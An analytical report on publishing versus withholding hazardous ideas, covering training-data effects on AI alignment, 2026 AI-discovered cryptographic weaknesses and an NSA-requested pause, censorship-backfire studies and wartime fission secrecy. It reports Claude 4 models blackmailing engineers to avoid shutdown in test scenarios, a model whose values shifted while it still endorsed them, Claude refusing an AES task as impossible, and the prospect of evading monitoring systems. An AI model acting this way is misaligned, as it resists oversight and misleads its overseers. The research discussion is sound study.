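The filtered model is the best evidence for Turner's argument, because it shows that ordinary writing about AI can affect a model's choices. Adding text about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on scenarios like those in the documents and not at all on the others. Once all four models had received the same assistant training, the one with this extra text chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one. However, adding such text only near the end of pretraining caused lasting increases. The model with extra text about aligned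 AI kept its advantage, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model, when both were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

These are small models making multiple-choice decisions, and the team could train each version only once. The results may not hold for a far larger model doing a long task.

The extra misaligned text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 4 billion words, as much as two million blog posts of 2,000 words each. If the effect grew in proportion to the text, one post would raise the misalignment rate by about three millionths of a percentage point. Leading developers train on much more text than this, which would dilute the post further. Proportional growth is only a guess, since text near the end of training had a larger effect, but no plausible correction makes an ordinary essay about AI risk dangerous in this way.

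### Evidence from larger models

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which left the models to fall back on expectations from pretraining. They trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

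*Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company as saying that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment shows only that good examples help. To find out whether fiction about evil AIs caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have had to train a similar model without that fiction.

Kumar and colleagues found that text about people can affect models too. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports that gave different accounts of why people use AI. The copy trained on accounts of users exploiting others attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. The model's beliefs changed somewhat even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text.

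By this reasoning, a company's report on criminal misuse could also be hazardous training text. But an accurate report would not present exploitation as the main reason people use AI, as the invented documents did. Kumar and colleagues also trained an already finished model on the documents, and at that stage a small amount of text can have a large effect. Their results give companies a good reason to state in such reports how rare misuse is, but not to stop publishing them.

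### Filtering, markers, positive text and silence

Developers can filter their training data, which leaves writers free to publish. An earlier proposal, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, suggested that a crude version would leave out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and machine-learning papers altogether. But a model trained without material on AI risk would be less useful to safety researchers and worse at explaining the risk to officials and the public. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering selectively, for instance to remove details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. That seems better, because it targets text that could give a model a specific advantage. In the test, filtering lowers the probability of harm from publication, so writers have less reason to withhold.

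Writers can also ask developers to leave a page out of training data, for example by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers know about the marker and respect it. It also fails if someone copies the text without the marker. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* wanted site owners to block the programs that collect training data, but admitted that no method was foolproof. A reader of *Consider keeping your threat models private* proposed showing some posts only to logged-in users, which would also put off casual human readers.

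Markers and blocks preserve most of B, the defensive benefit of publishing, because people can still read the work. But they may fail to keep the work out of training data, and the writer can't check whether they succeeded. Even if a developer leaves a marked page out of training, a model that can search the web might read the page while carrying out a task.

Adding positive text worked better than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, and it doesn't require anyone to withhold ideas. Adding the text lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Many of the added documents described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the model still learned about the danger.

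But the benefit may be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a similar method on models with up to 110 billion parameters. In their main experiment, a model had to assign ships to trading routes. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of text that favoured following a charter over maximising profit, then showed it 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% if just 164 of the examples favoured profit. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

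This is discouraging for developers who hope to make models behave well by adding text, but it also weakens the case for withholding ideas. The same number of contrary examples cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model trained on text that favoured profit. If later training can so easily override millions of words written to shape a model, it can probably override the influence of a few forum posts.

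Not posting is the only one of these remedies that deprives people of the information, so it has the highest B and C. Researchers outside the main organisations would not know which dangers insiders took most seriously, and nobody else could correct the insiders' mistakes. *Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes that most discussion should probably stay public. It recommends privacy only for risks that have not been discussed publicly, are far from obvious, or would be especially horrific.

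*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, an essay on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects silence more firmly. It argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous could work out that resources are useful and that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals. It also argues that an AI that becomes unsafe when people criticise it is badly designed, and that its developer should not expect the public to keep quiet. The first argument is less convincing for present models, whose behaviour depends on their training text, and for technical details that a model could not easily work out. The second correctly places responsibility on developers, because they can filter their data and retrain their models, whereas a writer can only withhold an argument, which keeps it from human readers too.

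D is therefore tiny for a general argument that AI might deceive people or seek power, and the benefits of open debate are large. By contrast, a single page detailing a new way to evade a particular monitoring system might be enough to help a model or a person do so. The researcher should warn the developers privately first, as with a software flaw, and could then publish the general finding without the working details.

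## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Anthropic published attacks that nobody could use against a working system. But when Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, they told the US government and kept the details secret.

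Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards based on different problems, and organisations are slowly moving to them.

### What Anthropic published

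Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released on 28 July, describes two attacks found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious one was on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding and verifying the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

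The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore its strength by doubling the key size, but this would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over the alternatives.

The other attack concerned AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. The version studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often test weakened forms with fewer. The model made the best known attack on a seven-round form 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody could carry out even the faster attack, because the attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

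Anthropic notified HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. It then released both methods in full, with working code for the HAWK attack. Publishing the HAWK attack had an obvious benefit, because dropping a weak candidate is much easier than replacing a standard already in use. Publication also let outsiders check the results. The AES attack needed this because the model had found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

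On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. One describes a new attack that would require a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic had shown the results to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel found that the attack did not break the standards but expected it to improve. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice system.

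### What the two companies withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had independently discovered flaws in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, correcting a few lines of code will not remove them. The companies did not name any algorithm, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

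| Finding | Is the target in use? | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No, it is a candidate | Full method and working code |
| Seven-round AES | No, it is a weakened form for study | Full method |
| Lattice attack | Yes, but the attack does not break it | Full papers |
| Weaknesses reported to the government | Yes | Confirmation that they exist |

Outside scientists cannot check the last of these. The closest to independent confirmation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US government had briefed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery new and valid. He also said it posed no immediate threat.

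It is unclear where the companies draw the line between publishing and withholding. They said that the withheld weaknesses, like the published ones, were not an immediate threat to the public, so they presumably judged that someone could turn the withheld ones into a working attack much sooner. In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and said that academia, government and industry should all help to answer. By December, the companies and the government had decided, mostly in private, how to handle this case.

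Withholding the attack methods probably does less harm here than in the biological cases, because the remedy, replacing the weak algorithm, already exists. Public-health laboratories wanted the bird flu mutations so that they could look for them, and DNA suppliers needed the altered toxin sequences to repair their software. A bank needs to know which algorithm to replace, but not how the attack works. In the test for withholding, B is therefore small for the method and much larger for the algorithm's name.

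### From private reports to a public warning

Most press accounts centre on the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own secrets. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The government then asked them to pause.

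VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with the joint statement, since a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. The statement does not say how close the weaknesses come to a working attack.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). An earlier *New York Times* report said that any further work would be left to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

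| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and government discuss progress in private | Press, unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic's cryptography research goes on hold | Press, one unnamed source |
| November | Google's comes almost to a standstill | Press, unnamed sources |
| By 30 November | Rumours spread that Anthropic has broken a major cipher | Social media |
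| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | Company |
| 30 November | A report says OpenAI has paused work on possible breakthroughs | Press |
| 2 December | The NSA tells operators of classified systems to upgrade faster, and three US bodies confirm that companies have disclosed discoveries | Official |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards | Official |
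| 3 December | Reports link the warning to unpublished findings and the pauses to the NSA | Press, unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the findings | Companies |
| 6 December | Reports add Google's pause and proposed new restrictions | Press, unnamed sources |

No company has publicly confirmed a pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied, and the joint statement of 5 December does not mention one. Anthropic published the lattice papers in November, so if it did pause in October, the pause may have applied only to new research or to certain kinds of cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the arrangement when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees it.

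The official statements are firmer evidence, but they contain little detail. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies said that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use. This does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat, such as an expensive attack on a few valuable targets. The companies' later wording, that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", does not rule it out either.

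The warning quickly caused confusion. *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (retort, 2026) reproduces a 30 November post in which *WIRED* dismissed "doomsday rumors" because Anthropic's forthcoming papers concerned post-quantum systems. *WIRED* was right about the papers, but the companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The rumours were therefore closer to the truth than the post suggested, even if nobody had broken a major cipher.

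Two days later, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's warning as a response to the lattice papers. A reader could easily have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones and put off adopting them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Matishak and Martin noticed on the same day that the agency's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and referred to several companies, but they could not tell which findings it meant. The companies did not clarify this until 5 December.

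Cryptocurrencies depend on digital signatures to prove ownership, and Geo News reports that the official warning triggered a dramatic fall in bitcoin's price. Rumours and press reports were spreading in the same week, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the warning caused. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms.

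### A warning that also tells attackers where to look

The companies and the government had a good reason to announce something, because replacing cryptography is slow and expensive and few organisations will hurry without being told why. After the announcement, Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own transitions, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish theirs in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) lists eight large technology companies that backed the government's call. A cryptographer interviewed for the article called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", which may partly explain why it worked.

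But the announcement also created an attention hazard. A rival deciding whether to spend millions of dollars searching for a weakness now knows that one exists, that it is mathematical and that current AI models can find it. This knowledge may help the rival a great deal, because knowing that someone else has succeeded is a good reason to persist. In the AES work that Anthropic published in July, Claude at first refused to look seriously for a better attack because it considered the task impossible, and it succeeded after a researcher told it to keep trying.

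The NSA's practical guidance gave away still more by telling operators of classified systems to find and remove several older methods, some of which are widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that any of them was broken, and the government had not approved them for classified systems in the first place. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders nevertheless searched the guidance for clues. The maintainer of a respected cryptographic library inferred a likely target from the algorithms the NSA singled out, and a well-known security writer repeated a tip that named one.

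These guesses may be wrong. If they are right, the algorithm's name stayed secret for about two days after the warning. Secrecy after that would have done little to hinder a well-funded rival, who can read the same blogs, while ordinary organisations still had no official answer about what to replace first. Officials could have named the affected algorithms and withheld only the methods. That would have confirmed the target for attackers, but it would also have prevented the mistake about the lattice standards and spared some organisations an unnecessary rush.

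Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, worries about that rush because hurried upgrades cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline. He complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said almost nothing. Its one statement, posted late on 3 December, named no algorithm and seemed to cover only the lattice research. Soghoian understands that the experts who had been briefed were sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. If so, the people best able to correct the rumours were unable to, as also happened during LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk.

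### Whether to slow the research itself

The reported pause goes further than withholding because it stops researchers from making discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, opposes this, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing cryptography makes it stronger. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

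The field's history strongly supports her argument. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and a pause leaves weak ciphers in use with no well-meaning researchers looking for their flaws. The two companies' separate discoveries also suggest that others will find similar weaknesses before long. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weakness, and their laboratories are among the best equipped in the world, so their success is a poor guide to how soon anyone else will succeed.

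Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement, in a passage defending their pre-release tests of what models can do. They could agree with her and still withhold their methods without contradiction. A pause, if they agreed to one, would be harder to reconcile with her argument.

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Goldwasser's point about rediscovery doesn't fully address this fear, because a thief gets the finished method at once, while a rival starting from scratch needs time, computing power and some luck. If a laboratory can't protect its most dangerous results, a pause at least limits how many there are to steal. But better security would also reduce this risk without stopping the search for weaknesses, and the companies say they have tightened their security.

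The pause has also delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has already lasted about two-thirds as long as the American lead. The comparison is rough because the 90-day estimates are for general ability, and a laboratory could be well ahead or behind in cryptography. Work may also have continued in the small teams that the NSA reportedly wanted.

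The agency is considering more lasting restrictions, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at important findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing the results of their own research. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could carry on.

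The first look is the hardest of these proposals to defend as a way of deciding what to publish. An agency that breaks codes can exploit an unpublished weakness, so it has a conflict of interest in judging how long others should keep quiet. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and was exploiting them, but no public evidence shows that it did. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

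### The voluntary review of the early 1980s

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In the 1970s university researchers began designing strong encryption for public use, in a field governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineers' society to warn that discussing such work at international meetings could break export-control law. He said he was writing as a private citizen, but many researchers took the letter as a threat. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers himself to spare them the legal risk.

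The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions, including one by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried negotiating, and the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer.

In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication, and the agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Many researchers accepted this as better than the compulsory review that Inman had suggested Congress might impose. Some sent the agency a copy only when they sent one to colleagues, which gave it notice but little chance to stop a paper.

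Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that civilian computers needed the protection open research would provide, and that the agency had not shown enough danger to justify restraint.

The totals are uncertain, but authors probably submitted a few hundred papers at most, and the NSA asked for changes in only a handful. These figures, like the counts of flagged biology papers, can't show whether the review caught the dangerous work, especially since authors could choose not to submit sensitive results.

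The scheme faded during the 1980s as the field grew and fewer people felt obliged to take part. By 1989, a request not to publish could achieve little. That year, Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox employee, and agreed not to publish it when the agency objected. Someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, and eventually gave up most of those controls too.

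The early scheme kept some trust because it was public, had a written procedure and left the decision with the author. The 2026 arrangement has none of these features so far. The agency reportedly privately asked for a pause, and the public learned of it from leaks. A company that depends on the administration's goodwill may also not feel free to refuse, since VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

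Secrecy may be easier to maintain now than in the 1980s, at least for a few months. The National Security Agency then had to persuade hundreds of academics to withhold research that required only pencils and modest computers. Today a handful of companies control the strongest American models and can restrict access to results and stop customers from using the models to develop attacks. That advantage will shrink as other laboratories catch up, and it never applied to laboratories abroad.

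### How to tell later whether withholding worked

Nobody outside a small group knows which algorithms are affected, how much an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. It is also unknown whether the two companies found the same weakness and whether any government had found it first. Some of these facts will probably come out once most systems have been upgraded. The dates that will matter most then are when the companies reported the weakness and when somebody else found it.

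Suppose 80% of internet connections relied on the weak algorithm when the companies made their reports, and another group publishes the attack a year later, when 30% still do. Withholding would have kept the method from the public while half of all connections became safe. Reviewers would have to estimate how many of those connections would have been upgraded just as quickly after full publication. If the other group publishes after three months, when 75% of connections are still exposed, withholding will have achieved much less.

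The deadlines for upgrading suggest the benefit of withholding could be very uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading by the middle of 2027. Matishak and Martin give deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest, while Otto gives 2030 for the whole federal transition. NIST has said it will set an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. If a rival finds the weakness in 2028, withholding will have protected the AI companies and others that upgraded quickly, but many hospitals and government offices will still be vulnerable.

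Replacing a weak algorithm doesn't protect encrypted messages that were copied before the change. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Someone who copied a message in 2026 could still decrypt it in 2032, so the method may remain dangerous long after everyone has stopped using the algorithm. This is a reason to withhold the method for longer than the algorithm's name. The harm could also go unnoticed, because reading an old copy leaves no trace on the sender's computer.

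The companies could make the secrecy easier to judge later by giving dated, sealed records of the findings to a body that does not break codes. They have said they won't publish exact discovery timelines, which is reasonable while rivals might use them to learn how long the search took. But if the companies never release the dates, nobody can calculate how much time the secrecy gained.

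## What studies show about whether suppression backfires

Trying to suppress an idea sometimes draws attention to it. Roko's basilisk became famous after LessWrong banned it, the ferret studies made headlines when the US government asked for redactions, and bitcoin fell in the week of the official cryptography warning. But people remember these cases because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often or how badly suppression backfires.

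The Streisand effect is named after a 2003 case in which the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million over a picture of her house in an online archive of the California coast. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report that the picture was downloaded six times before the lawsuit, twice by her lawyers, and more than 420,000 times in the month after the publicity. Studies with comparison groups have found much smaller increases, and sometimes none. These studies mostly concern political censorship, and none of those described here covers scientific papers withheld for safety.

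### Blocked websites in China

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave a random subset of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet filters. Nearly half of the students given the software never used it, and almost none of those who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

For four months, some of the students with the software also received small incentives to visit Western news sites. They kept reading these sites after the incentives stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how useful the news would be. The experiment is close to a controlled test of an attention hazard, because everyone with the software could reach the same information, but usually only those given incentives read it. However,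 a reward is a stronger push than a mere mention.

A sudden block had a different effect. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which many people in mainland China used to share photographs. Hobbs and Roberts counted the people posting from the mainland each day in a large sample of location-tagged posts. The daily average fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it, a drop of 47%, and there was no sign of new users joining out of curiosity.

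Users who stayed on Instagram needed software to get around the filters, and many evidently downloaded it. One such program rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. It also let people reach sites the government had blocked for years. Twitter sign-ups on the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. Twitter use in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, did not jump, so news of the protests probably doesn't explain the mainland rise.

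Most of the newcomers followed entertainers and sports stars, but some soon began discussing politics. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown also increased. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted Instagram back used a tool that also gave them access to other blocked material. Withholding a technical idea could have a similar side effect if people come across other hazardous results while searching for it.

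### Banned books and jailed critics

Book bans in American schools and libraries are a clearer example of the Streisand effect. In *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) analysed library loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. They compared the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 books on other subjects that had been borrowed about as often. In the six months after a title's first ban, its loans rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books. The estimate ranged from about 9% to 34% depending on how the analysis treated bans in other states. Loans of the two groups had followed similar trends before the bans, which makes it less likely that the 25 titles were becoming popular anyway.

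The increase came from books by lesser-known authors and those most visible on Twitter. It also appeared in states with no bans, where readers heard about the controversy and could still borrow the book. Records from Seattle suggest that some of the extra readers there were children, whom the bans aimed to protect. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues had no figures for the individual libraries that removed a book, so they could not tell whether the bans worked locally.

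Loans of the other 443 banned titles showed no detectable change. Most had appeared only in mass bans of eight or more books, and they received less press and social media attention.

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied 36 well-known Saudis whom the government jailed in connection with their online activity. They compared changes in tweets and Google searches around the arrests with changes around randomly chosen dates. Saudi searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests but soon returned to normal. The jump was too brief to show up in this comparison, but a separate trend analysis detected it.

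Prison made the critics themselves more cautious. On a scale from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive), their posts about the regime averaged −0.7 in the month before arrest and 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year they became critical again, but less so than before their arrest.

The arrests did not quieten other people. Followers mentioned and shared the prisoners' posts about as often as before, and their own posts became more critical, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. Similar critics who had stayed out of prison kept posting as before. But the study may understate how well the arrests worked, because Pan and Siegel could include only the 36 of the 49 prisoners they identified who still had active Twitter accounts in January 2017. The missing 13 may include the people whom prison silenced most completely.

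### Wanting something and looking for it

Psychologists have a theory that people want what is forbidden because of reactance, the drive to restore a freedom that has been threatened or removed (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018, *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory*). Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested this by telling people that a speech had been censored. They varied whether the censor was attractive, whether the censor was an expert, and whether the listeners already agreed with the speech. In all cases but one, censorship made people want to hear the speech more. In an earlier experiment, people who were told that a speech had been censored moved towards its position before hearing it.

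Finding a hidden document takes more effort than telling an experimenter that you want to hear a speech. The Beijing students could reach banned news with a few clicks, but hardly any of them did. They may not have felt much reactance, since the filters had been there for years and took away nothing they were used to having.

Reactance also seems to have only modest effects on what people come to believe. *Message Effects on Psychological Reactance* (2026) pools studies of persuasive messages and finds a correlation of −0.23 between anger at a message and how persuasive it was, so anger accounted for about 5% of the variation in persuasion. Those studies were not about censored material, so they are only indirect evidence. The laboratory work explains why a ban might create curiosity, but it can't show how many people will act on that curiosity.

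### What makes backfire more likely

The field studies differ in ways that suggest when a restriction draws attention.

| Restriction | How noticeable it was | How people could get the material | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing block on foreign news in China | Routine | With cheap software | Few looked, even with free software |
| Sudden block of Instagram | Obvious to every user | With the same kind of software | Almost half of users left, and many others gained access to more banned sites |
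| Bans on 25 American books | Repeated press and online coverage | From other libraries | Loans rose by about 12% |
| Bans on 443 other books | Less coverage | From other libraries | No detectable change |
| Arrests of Saudi critics | Widely reported | By searching a name | Searches rose briefly |

Software for bypassing China's filters was available before and after the Instagram block, and readers could borrow both groups of banned books elsewhere. So ease of access alone does not explain the differences. People responded when they noticed the restriction, particularly if it interrupted something they already did.

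People are less likely to notice a gradual restriction. The Chinese government slowed Google down for several years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have led people to drift away from it without giving them a sudden reason to get round the filters. The Open Technology Fund points out that such measures have large effects because they make information harder to retrieve, though rarely impossible.

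A public dispute also helps information spread. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a forum essay, argues that censorship attracts attention because conflict is interesting, hiding something suggests that it is valuable, and censorship offends people. A target who gives in quietly is unlikely to cause a scandal, but one who fights back and knows how to use the media may cause a large one. The essay distinguishes censorship from conspicuous secrecy about one's own information, which can also attract attention but involves no quarrel with a victim. An author who voluntarily withholds a paper therefore avoids one of the main reasons suppression backfires.

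Jansen and Martin describe five ways in which powerful censors reduce outrage:

- They hide the censorship.
- They discredit its target.
- They lie about what happened or play it down.
- They use courts and other official channels to make it look fair.
- They intimidate or reward the people involved.

Censors can avoid a backlash by hiding the censorship. Soviet officials cut passages from Lenin's supposedly complete works and concealed the cuts. In other cases, only part of the public finds out. Specialists knew about Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and its allies, long before Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made most people aware of such programmes. Jansen and Martin compare this to an onion, in which people near the centre know a great deal and those in the outer layers know nothing. Such partial secrecy can prevent a public scandal, but it protects less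 against technical misuse, because the best-informed people are often the ones who could use the idea.

A researcher can keep quiet about a result without discrediting or threatening anyone, but doing so conflicts with transparency measures such as the public log of restrictions that Navaie proposed. In the test for withholding, a log should reduce C, the harm from lost trust, but it may increase A, the harm from attention. The studies suggest that a routine log entry would attract much less attention than a public argument over a single paper, although nobody seems to have tested this.

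### The successes that nobody counts

Suppression is easiest to notice when it fails, so the known cases are a biased sample, as with the basilisk. The Hill reports that between 82% and 97% of American book bans go unreported, which means about five to 32 unreported bans for each one in the news.

The library study's estimate depended heavily on which titles were included. Across all 468 banned titles, the estimated rise in loans was 1.6%, barely distinguishable from zero. Applying the result for the 25 best-known titles to all the others would have overestimated the effect about sevenfold. Even the full list leaves out any bans that nobody recorded.

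*Exploring the Streisand Effect* notes that Google receives a vast number of requests to remove links, and almost none of them causes a scandal. Its author's best guess is that backfire on a national scale is rare, but he found hardly any attempts to measure how often it happens. Jansen and Martin, who sympathise with the targets of censorship, also think that the powerful usually win. They admit that they could study only cases in which secrecy had failed at least a little, because completely successful censorship leaves nothing to study.

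The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If withholding a hazardous method led a foreign government to search for it, find it and keep it secret, that would be a serious failure, but outsiders would probably count the case as a success or not know about it.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced this problem in early 1939, when they knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and that might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues in America and Europe to keep their measurements from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing his, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, so Szilard and Fermi published too.

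In April 1939 the Paris group published an estimate that each fission of a uranium nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Historians often connect the letter with the Paris paper, which is plausible, but German chemists had discovered fission, and the Paris group had already reported in March that it released neutrons. Withholding the April estimate might only have delayed the letter.

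American physicists were more willing to withhold results after war broke out in Europe. In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee to review sensitive papers. Under this voluntary scheme, an editor who had doubts about a paper on fission could send it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a few other physicists and then told the editor whether to hold it back.

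Journals recorded the date each paper arrived and could print it later with that date, so authors kept the credit for their discoveries. The letter reporting the discovery of plutonium, for example, reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941 and appeared in 1946. This practice removed one of the main reasons for refusing to wait, the fear that a rival will publish first.

In June 1940, before the system was fully in place, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. In the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth nevertheless judged the system very successful in preventing publication. He also noted that the committee soon had hardly any papers to review, because most of the physicists had moved to war work.

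The best-known argument that this secrecy mattered concerns graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi's group at Columbia University found that graphite absorbed few enough to be promising. Fermi wanted to publish the measurements, but Szilard objected, and the group kept them secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded, probably because his sample was impure, that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from one Norwegian plant that the Allies later attacked. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have realised that his own result was wrong.

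The historian Mark Walker has questioned this account. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain the result. Army officials knew that purer graphite might be suitable but judged it too expensive to produce, since heavy water seemed easier to get. Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would have needed a huge industrial programme to make a bomb, and its leaders never committed to one. Fermi's silence may have deprived the German project of a useful correction, but the evidence does not show that it changed the outcome.

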